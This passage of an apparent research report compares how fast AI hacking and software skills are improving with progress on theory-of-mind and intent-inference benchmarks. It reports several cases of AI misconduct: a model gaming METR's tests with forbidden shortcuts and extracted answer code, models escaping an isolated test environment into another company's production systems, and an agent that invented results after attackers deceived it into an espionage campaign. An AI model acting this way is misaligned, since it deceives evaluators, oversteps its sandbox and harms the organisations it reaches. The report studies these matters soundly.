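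Difficulty labels also change meaning from one test to the next. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes an earlier set of Irregular's evaluations, in which leading models went from almost no success on hard tasks in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. A year later, a much stronger model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges in the new set, so joining the two series would make it seem that models had got worse.

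New tests can also saturate quickly. ExploitBench measures whether models can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used it for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the best models in that assessment achieved the most severe outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. By September, OpenAI was reporting a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, according to SecurityWeek.

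Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, run and modify. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the range once in ten attempts. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

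More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open model from October matched a closed model from June on three new, better-secured ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Open models appear to be improving at least as fast as closed ones, so the trend in hacking does not depend on one or two companies.

### Agents compared with people

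The research organisation RAND has compared agents with people on the same capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the first study, novices and more technical users had eight hours and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference to their results.

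*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, using two models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

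This is strong evidence that the skill has become much easier to obtain, but it doesn't give a rate of progress, because the models were newer and also worked as agents, whereas the earlier ones had only given advice. Some of the improvement may have come from the switch to agents. A novice who doesn't know what to ask gets little out of a chatbot, however capable it is, but only has to give an agent the goal. Hacking can therefore become more accessible even if models don't get better at understanding their users.

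Some of the times and costs are probably also too low. In one case, an agent benefited from progress a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such challenges may be nearly saturated and that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

### The trend in software engineering

METR originally estimated that the software time horizon doubled every 7 months, based on models released since 2019. It later added longer tasks to its suite and removed flawed ones. After that update, the post *METR Time Horizons* puts the pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

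The main estimates for hacking and software compare as follows.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking (November 2025) | not stated | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, hacking (February 2026) | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
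| METR, software | since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, software (AISI's calculation) | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The recent figures for hacking and software are close, given that the results of two tests of software skill alone can differ twofold. This is unsurprising, since hacking depends heavily on programming. Lyptus's and METR's figures both show faster progress in recent years than over the longer period.

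These trends become hard to track after spring 2026. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best-known chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

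Cheating has made the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may penalise it on tasks it could have completed honestly.

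METR's most recent evidence about the pace of progress comes from eleven weeks its staff spent inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

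The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. One possible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later speedup. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

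Epoch AI's index tracked METR's time horizon at its launch. If Anthropic's index tracked it in the same way, doubling the index's pace would shorten the time horizon's doubling time from about four months to about two. METR's tasks are too short to check this.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is stronger evidence that progress has sped up than it is for any particular figure. It also counts against a forecast in *METR Time Horizons* that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending. Anthropic, at least, showed no sign of a slowdown by October 2026.

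### Why "well-specified" matters

METR's finding applies to *well-specified* tasks, which contain all the information needed to do them and have clear criteria for success. The tasks in its time-horizon suite are well specified, and a program can score them. The people METR timed as a baseline generally got the same instructions as the agents. METR points out that most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a project. It compares the people it timed to new employees or freelancers, and expects someone who already knew the project to be faster.

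This is the most important limit on the technical trend for the comparison with social understanding. In a METR version of the online shop's task, the instructions would have to say that customers must not be charged twice, because otherwise the marking would be unfair. Whoever wrote them would already have worked out what the owner needed, and the model would only have to do the programming. A doubled pace of progress on such tasks is therefore compatible with any rate of progress in inferring intent, including none.

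Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, similarly notes that much of the evidence in the assessment of Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to more complicated work. Hacking tests have the same limit, because the model knows from the start what counts as success and doesn't have to satisfy a client whose instructions are incomplete.

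In METR's original study, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which have more features of real work, such as changing conditions or unclear feedback. In later work, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be unusable, for instance because it is badly documented or doesn't fit the rest of the project.

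Both findings show that agents perform worse on messy work, but neither shows that they improve more slowly on it. Kwa and colleagues found that agents had improved at a similar pace on the more and less messy halves of the study's longer tasks. This is the best evidence that the technical trend isn't limited to artificial exercises. However, the study ended in early 2025, before developers had made much use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That training rewards what a program can check, so the two rates may have diverged since then. Messiness also covers more than missing information about what a person wants, so equal progress on messy tasks would not establish equal progress in inferring intent.

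A time horizon is also an average, and models can do much better on some tasks than on others of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how readily people treat the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job.

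### How the flaws affect the level and the rate

A flaw that makes every model's measured time horizon too short by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. A flaw distorts the doubling time only if it affects newer models more or less than older ones. The table compares the test results with what models could do in real conditions.

| Flaw | Measured level | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
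| Token limits | Too low | Too low |
| No active defenders | Too high | Direction unknown |
| Human times from people new to the project | Too high | Little effect if the error is the same for all lengths |
| Estimated human times | Either direction | Wrong if the error grows or shrinks with task length |
| Few long tasks | Less certain, in either direction | Less certain, in either direction |
| Saturated scores | Too low | Too low |
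| Undetected cheating | Too high | Too high if newer models cheat more |
| Tidy, automatically marked tasks | Too high for ordinary work | Possibly too high since 2025 |

Token limits strongly affect measured time horizons. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token limit was raised from 2 million to 10 million. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is very low for a serious attacker. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so at the same price per token an attempt in the narrow suite would cost about $2. The limit also makes progress look slower than it is, because recent models benefit more from additional tokens than older ones do.

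Errors in human times are harder to correct. AISI first estimated that The Last Ones would take an expert 14 hours, then revised that to about 20. If a time-horizon task had the same error, models would appear to have gained half a doubling without improving. METR's baseline also has a bias opposite to the one in the table, because it counts only the times of people who succeeded, and those who would have needed longest are the most likely to have given up. This probably matters most for long tasks. If so, METR understates their length and therefore recent progress.

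Saturation flattens raw scores, but it can make a fitted time horizon rise sharply because there are too few failures to constrain the curve. This is why AISI's estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have very large upper error bars. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

The lack of defenders is the most serious problem in judging what a model could do to a real organisation. The older ranges don't penalise a model for setting off an alarm. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC report from March 2026 that found the models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect, so a capable security team might have stopped an attack that succeeded in a test. These tests would miss any progress models have since made in avoiding detection. Without such progress, the scores exaggerate how quickly the danger to defended networks is growing.

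### Evidence from real systems

Real incidents avoid some of these problems, but they don't form a steady series that could be used to calculate a rate. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month, had a horizon of only 16 minutes in AISI's suite. A short horizon for an unaided agent evidently doesn't rule out a serious attack when people organise the work and make the main decisions.

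During the campaign, the agent overstated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work. They had also tricked it into believing it was doing legitimate security testing. A model that was better at inferring its users' intentions might have noticed the deception and so been harder to misuse.

By 2026 models were finding serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had autonomously found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped what the company believed was an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were following instructions to look for paths through a computer system, with reduced safeguards and no reliably enforced boundaries. Because they reached production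 systems, the incident is direct evidence that their hacking skill carries over to at least some real targets.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "capability and reliability are advancing at different rates". Their examples show technical skill alongside poor reliability and a weak grasp of what operators would have allowed, but they don't show how fast each is improving. Technical skill has a measured trend, although the recent part is unclear, and comparing rates would require a trend for social understanding too.

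## Tests of whether models track what people believe and want

Researchers have tested language models on theory of mind more often than on any other part of social understanding. Most of the tests adapt stories that psychologists wrote for children. Few researchers have given the same test to models released years apart, so there is no long, steady series of results like AISI's for hacking or METR's for software. When researchers have repeated a test this way, scores have risen a good deal, but the size of the rise varies greatly between tests.

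### The false-belief task

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known version of the false-belief test in the early 1980s. A boy called Maxi and his mother store chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Children then have to predict where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know that the chocolate has moved. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* reports that in the original study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

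Anyone who reports where the chocolate is now will get this wrong, but someone who always names its old location will get it right without thinking about Maxi. Good tests therefore also include true-belief stories, in which Maxi sees his mother move the chocolate.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave 40 false-belief tasks to eleven models. Each task had one false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories and reversed versions of all four, and a model had to get all eight right to solve it. The older models solved none of the tasks. A version of GPT-3 from November 2022 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from March 2023 each solved 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds did in earlier studies. Kosinski suggested that something like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

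The all-or-nothing scoring makes this progress look more sudden than it was. If a model's eight answers on each task were independent, a model that solved 20% of tasks would get 82% of individual stories right, and one that solved 75% would get 96% right.

Tomer Ullman raised a more damaging objection in 2023, when he showed that GPT-3 failed after he changed the stories in ways that seem trivial to people. A model that understood why Maxi looks in the blue cupboard should still answer correctly after such changes.

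Newer models do much better with such changes. Ullman's stories are public and may have entered the training data, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) introduces 14 new ones based on the same principles. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. When asked what Jake believes is in the box, Claude, with its thinking mode off, answered shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. With thinking on, Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 stories. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 9.5 out of 14.

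No model got full marks on the other four stories, in which the moved object is in plain sight. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is at school. Adu can see the flower as soon as he walks in, but Claude predicted that he would look on the chest, and called the story a classic false belief task. De Haan and colleagues think people solve such stories by picturing the scene, which a language model may be unable to do. Claude's remark also fits a simpler explanation, that it recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the usual answer. Without human answers to the same stories, it is hard to tell how obvious the right answer is to people.

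### Following who knows what in a conversation

*FANToM*, the test used earlier to illustrate doublings, is closer to everyday life. The model reads a whole conversation and answers three types of question about a piece of information someone shared in it. Belief questions ask what a given person thinks the answer to a factual question is, answerability questions ask who could answer that question correctly, and access questions state the information and ask who knows it.

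The strict "All" score requires every answer in a set to be right, which guards against luck and superficial cues. GPT-4 had the best result in 2023, at 12.3%. In the 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for people.

The rerun used 174 of the original 870 question sets, chosen to keep the same mix of conversation lengths, simpler and more complex beliefs, and information heard by everyone or only some people. At this sample size, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score is about seven percentage points either way, which still leaves a clear gap between the model and the people tested.

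The models' remaining weakness was mostly in questions that required a list. They did much better when choosing between two descriptions of what someone believed than when naming everyone who knew something. People scored about the same on every type of question, as one would expect if they answered them all from a single understanding of the conversation.

The models also made opposite kinds of mistake. In one conversation, Nathaniel joins after Josue has described how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities, but Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew what Josue had said. In another, GPT-5.5 was too cautious and left a participant, Cash, off a list because he had not explicitly acknowledged something that others had discussed in front of him. Making models more or less likely to assume that people know something would fix one of these errors and worsen the other.

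Some of the official answers are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, then Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, since she wasn't there. A model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. This answer is at least as good as the official one, but under the strict rule the model fails the whole set. Such errors matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

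The scores from 2023 and 2026 are not strictly comparable. The original study graded free-text answers by matching strings and measuring similarity of meaning, which could reject a correct answer that was worded unexpectedly. The rerun used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to grade answers. If the old method was harsher, the rerun overstates both the models' progress and how close they are to human performance, since the human score comes from the original study. The conversations had also been public for more than two years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

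De Haan and colleagues reproduce another study's strict *FANToM* scores for some of the years in between. These may not be exactly comparable with the earliest and latest scores.

| Model | Release | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.1% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 67.4% |

The best scores apparently rose unevenly. GPT-4o scored no better than GPT-4, but o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, scored much higher. Since then, the best scores have risen by about 0.6 log-odds a year measured from o1-preview, or 1.0 measured from DeepSeek-R1. The data are too sparse to show whether belief tracking has sped up or slowed down since late 2024, a period of fast progress in hacking and software.

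### The effect of model size

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* found that, across 17 open-weight models, larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones. This pattern is especially clear in OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. The scores below are from the end of pretraining, averaged over two ways of asking the question. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network.

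| Parameters | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27% | 76% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 30% | 84% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 55% | 73% |

On false-belief stories alone, the models go from well below chance to better than most children. The average across story types, which a model cannot raise by always giving the same kind of answer, improves more slowly. The largest model seems to have learned something about belief, but its false-belief score overstates how much.

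Much of the models' difficulty with these tests comes from the word "thinks". When the test ended with what the character "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model got 94% of false-belief stories right but only 19% of true-belief ones. When it ended with where the character goes to get the object, the model got 54% of false-belief stories and 90% of true-belief ones right. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* suggests this is because people tend to say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they doubt it or know it is shut, and otherwise say that Alex knows. A model may therefore have learned to treat "thinks" as a sign that the belief is false.

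To test this explanation, the researchers isolated the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes "thinks" questions from the others in the 7-billion-parameter model. When they added this pattern while the model read a question without the word, the model became more likely to attribute a false belief. This improved its performance on false-belief stories and worsened it on true-belief ones.

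*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open-weight models with 613 people. The word "thinks" biased people towards the false-belief answer about as strongly as it biased the typical model, so this bias alone doesn't prove that models lack an understanding of belief. However, people took much more account of what the character had seen than the models did.

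Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their answers depending on whether the character had seen the object move. The best model got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions had a detectable effect.

Both studies used the same 192 passages, 16 variants of each of 12 scenarios. Their agreement shows that the effect of size holds across many models, but not that it would hold on other tests. Trott and colleagues also left out closed models, including the most capable ones, because their size and training are secret, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of the two.

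### The effect of training models to reason

The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning training helps with theory of mind as it does with maths and code.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps. On their altered stories, Claude earned 10 out of 14 points with thinking on and 7 with it off. They think reasoning makes a model better at finding the right answer when a story is confusing, rather than giving it new social abilities. If so, the effect should be largest where a single mistake ruins the score, and the jump on *FANToM* fits that. But o3-mini, a smaller model also trained to reason, scored below 2% on *FANToM* even at its highest effort setting, so reasoning training was not enough on its own.

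*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, and which did better depended on the test. Reasoning models did slightly better on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states. On ToMATO, which tests understanding of the mental states of people in conversation, the ordinary model scored higher in every pair. Results were mixed on HiToM, which tests reasoning about beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels deep. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest, which suggests that more thinking lowered its score.

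Part of that decline may come from the experimental set-up. The researchers limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English text. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM were concentrated in responses of that length, so some of them may be unfinished answers. A reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, went from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers made it stop thinking and answer after 1,500 tokens. They see this as evidence that long deliberation does harm, but the score may also have risen simply because the model now finished its answers.

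HiToM has faulty answer keys as well. Each of its 600 questions appears twice, and *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two copies had different official answers for 138 questions. A model that always answered both copies the same way could score at most 88.5% overall, and at most 77% at the fourth level, where 55 of the 120 questions are affected. The best results are close enough to these limits that small differences between models mean little.

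You et al. built a stricter test of nested beliefs and gave it to four recent models in September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6 Sol. On fourth-level questions, these models averaged 20.0% without extended thinking and 60.5% with it. This is the largest gain from reasoning in any of these studies, and these are the newest models tested.

The results are easier to reconcile if reasoning mainly helps models keep track of complicated sequences of events. Following who saw what through a long story is similar to following the variables in a program, so it makes sense that the same training helps with both. The ordinary models had a small advantage on ToMATO, whose conversations leave more to interpretation. If that holds for newer models, reasoning training would improve belief tracking along with coding but help less with interpreting people.

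### A game of secret hints

Decrypto is a board game in which players have to think about what others know. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns it into a test for models. Two partners, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Alice receives a code, say 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit: "bass" for jazz, "Zeus" for thunder and "takeoff" for plane. Bob and their opponent, Eve, both try to work out the code. Eve hasn't seen the keywords, but she can learn from the hints and codes of earlier rounds. Alice and Bob lose if Bob misunderstands twice or Eve guesses correctly twice, so Alice needs hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't.

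The game also includes experiments adapted from child psychology. One is based on a test in which a child sees a sweet box that turns out to contain pencils. Eve guesses the keywords, then learns the real ones. In separate prompts, she has to say what she believed before and what another interceptor who hadn't seen them would believe. In another, Alice has to predict Eve's guess. If Alice almost always predicts that Eve will crack the code, she is failing to account for the fact that Eve can't see the keywords.

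*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* found that models played the word game Decrypto worse than people and worse than simple programs that choose words by statistical similarity. The leading reasoning models did significantly worse on the paper's psychological experiments than older models. The 2026 conference version repeated this finding and compared the models' gaps to those of children under five.

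Because this is a fall, it doesn't depend on the choice of scale, but part of it may have a technical cause. In the strict version of the sweet-box experiment, the model passes only if it reproduces its own earlier guess, which it cannot see. The researchers removed the randomness from models' answers where they could, but many reasoning models don't allow this, so such a model might guess differently each time and fail for that reason. A more lenient version avoids the problem by requiring only that the answer differ from the real keywords. The finding also covers only models available by August 2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

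### Emotions, wants and perceptions

The broadest of these tests, *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), covers 46 kinds of task from psychology. It gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice items, which they had to answer without reasoning first. Llama 2, from July 2023, scored between 45% and 55%, depending on its size. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, scored above 80%.

Most models scored between 80% and 95% on tasks about emotions, desires and non-literal language. On tasks about what another person can perceive, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models averaged under 30% on some perception tasks even though people agreed completely on the answers.

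GPT-5.1 scored 62% on a task about seeing and knowing and 96% on one about hidden emotions. Children acquire these skills in roughly the opposite order. They learn early that someone who hasn't looked inside a box doesn't know what is in it, and only later that people can hide their feelings. One likely reason for the model's scores is that novels and advice columns discuss hidden feelings at length, while writers rarely state that people can't see through walls. The models in the perception tests also had to answer without reasoning first, so newer models might do better with time to reason.

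High scores on emotion tests deserve some caution. In a written scene, the relevant details have already been selected, whereas in real life much of the skill is in noticing them. The options also include the right answer, so the model doesn't have to think of it. Tong and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write most of the items and rechecked those where it disagreed with human annotators, which may have favoured GPT-5.1 and similar models. In *NICE*, discussed earlier, models' rankings of responses matched experts' better than ordinary people's did, but agreeing with experts on paper shows knowledge of what is usually appropriate, not necessarily an ability to read a particular person.

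People's goals may be harder to infer than their beliefs. The text version of MMToM-QA, another benchmark, describes a character in a home and asks about the character's beliefs and goals. In the results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o got 74.5% of belief questions and 39.8% of goal questions right, while o1-preview got 96.0% and 51.0%. The scores don't establish whether goals are harder to infer in general or this benchmark's goal questions are just more difficult. But a model that answers nearly every belief question correctly can still misjudge what someone is trying to do, which is what an agent working for a user most needs to get right.

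### How fast the scores have risen

Three of the tests provide results far enough apart to calculate a rough rate.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Gain in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's tasks | 20% (GPT-3, November 2022) | 75% (GPT-4, June 2023) | about 4.3 |
| *FANToM*, strict score | 12.3% (GPT-4, 2023) | 67.4% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | about 0.95 |
| *CogToM* | about 50% (Llama 2, July 2023) | just over 80% (GPT-5.1, late 2025) | about 0.6 |

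The rate on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, was 1.76. Theory of mind therefore improved more slowly than software repair on two tests and much faster on the third. Kosinski's figure covers only seven months and probably reflects a sudden improvement. *CogToM*'s figure may even overstate the rate for the best models, since Llama 2 was not the best model available in July 2023.

The sevenfold spread in rates is more informative than any single row because all three tests are supposed to measure theory of mind. Their rates differ far more from one another than the *FANToM* rate differs from the software rate. The longer series suggest that theory of mind has improved more slowly than software skill, but this evidence is weak because we don't know how sensitive each test is to changes in ability.

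### What the tests measure

The most familiar threat to such tests is contamination, in which a model has seen the questions in training and may remember the answers. Researchers can rule this out when the training data are public, as *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* did for the OLMo models. New wording protects against memorised answers, but a model can still learn the standard plot without seeing a particular story. The OLMo models had not seen the test stories in training and still showed signs of a stock response to them.

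Tong and colleagues found that average scores were 90% to 100% on most questions of the kinds used in earlier benchmarks, but below 60% on many of those new to model testing. Familiarity or difficulty could explain the difference. Psychologists have used some of the new tasks for decades, though, so descriptions of them are probably in the training data too.

Another weakness is that questions can look harder than they are. You and colleagues give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" The question has four layers, but if all four people watched someone move the cake and saw one another watching, the answer is where the cake is. The researchers found that only 2.5% of the fourth-level questions in HiToM depended on a different event for each layer. A high score on HiToM is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep four perspectives apart.

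On their own questions, which do require this, GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% at the first level to 32.5% at the fourth without extended thinking. Twenty human participants averaged 33.3% across all levels and 6.7% at the fourth, although they could not reread the stories. Models outscored people here, but it would be odd to conclude that models understand people better, since hardly anyone needs a fourth-level belief to get through a conversation.

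The remedy proposed by You and colleagues also suggests that such questions mainly test record-keeping. They had each model write down who saw or heard what, and who knew about it, then used an ordinary program to look up the answer. Without extended thinking, average accuracy at the fourth level reached 70.3%, compared with 48.3% for the best alternative prompting method. When the records were correct, the program got every question right in the sample they checked. An agent that can write and run programs could use the same method, so a chat model's score may understate what an agent can do.

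The answer format can matter more than the question. You et al. asked models the same 900 questions both with free answers and with seven options to choose from.

| Model | Free answer | Seven options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks last when models write their own answers and first by a wide margin when they choose from options. Options raise its score by 3.2 log-odds, more than the whole improvement on *FANToM* between 2023 and 2026. They helped some models and hurt another, so no single correction would make the two formats comparable. Someone comparing an old multiple-choice score with a new free-answer score could find rapid progress or none, depending on the model.

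A more basic criticism is that these tests measure the wrong thing. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites a 2024 position paper by Riemer and colleagues whose title calls theory of mind benchmarks "broken" for language models. They argue that when a person correctly predicts what someone will do, we can usually expect them to act on the prediction, but we can't assume this of a language model. They would rather test whether a model adapts to a new partner as it learns how that partner behaves.

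This criticism is strongest against tests that use a short story with one question at the end, and weaker against Decrypto, where a model has to choose its hints with two other players in mind. The story tests still have some use, because a model that can't work out what someone believes will have trouble taking it into account. But a model may know that Maxi will look in the wrong cupboard and still not tell him where the chocolate is. The benchmark SimpleToM was designed to expose this gap.

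## Working out what a user needs from incomplete instructions

Researchers can compare social and technical skill more directly with software tasks than with stories about Maxi, because they can set the same task with complete and with incomplete instructions, as in the earlier online shop example. A model that succeeds only with complete instructions has the technical skill but fails to find out what the user needs.

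An agent can work out what a user needs from the project, or it can ask. Liu and colleagues had annotators look at the useful requirements that users added after an incomplete opening instruction in the 100 real coding sessions described earlier. Agents could have inferred 52% of these requirements from the state of the project, error messages or earlier parts of the session. For the rest, they would have had to ask or wait for the user to tell them. Some benchmarks test inference and others test asking, and the results are quite different.

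### How TiGanEval works

TiGanEval, the benchmark that includes the online shop's payment problem, tests how well an agent infers what a task requires. It distinguishes three sets of requirements. The *stated requirements* are what the user asks for, such as a module that retries failed payments. The *true requirements* are everything the finished work has to do, including charging each customer only once. The *inferred requirements* are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, which it can improve by investigating.

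Liu and colleagues tested agents on 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine learning experiments. For each task, they fixed five true requirements in advance, all of which a program can check. An agent succeeds only if its work meets all five. The user's opening message covers none of the requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%, which amounts to about 14% of all requirements. The agent has to discover the rest by reading the code and records or by running experiments.

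In one task, a fictional user called Marek wants a nightly check that a company's services still have the right settings, with a list of problems for the duty operator to work through each morning. He mentions that the old check raised false alarms when servers reported their settings in a different order, which gives the agent one of the five requirements. He doesn't say how to list a problem that disappears and later returns, but records of earlier runs show that it needs a new entry.

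If the submitted work fails, a user simulated by GPT-5.6-Terra describes one visible consequence, such as duplicate entries in the list, but never states the rule that the work broke. The agent can then revise its work, with a limit of four submissions.

Each model works under three conditions:

- *Literal*: the agent gets the incomplete message and has to do only what the user explicitly asks.
- *Partial*: the agent gets the same message, but its prompt tells it to treat the message as evidence and investigate the project.
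- *Full*: the agent gets the same prompt as in the partial condition, but the user's message states all five requirements. It can submit only once.

The difference between full and partial shows how much a model loses when it has to find the requirements itself, while partial minus literal is what it gains by trying to find them.

### What the models lost

Liu and colleagues tested twelve models. Four small open-weight models could hardly do the tasks even with full instructions. The results for the other eight follow, in order of their success with full instructions. "Share kept" is success at the first submission with partial instructions, divided by success with full instructions.

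| Model | Full | Partial, first submission | Share kept | Partial, after four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 5% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 17% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 7% | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 29% | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 14% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 31% | 60.9% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 35% | 62.5% |
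| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 23% | 45.3% |

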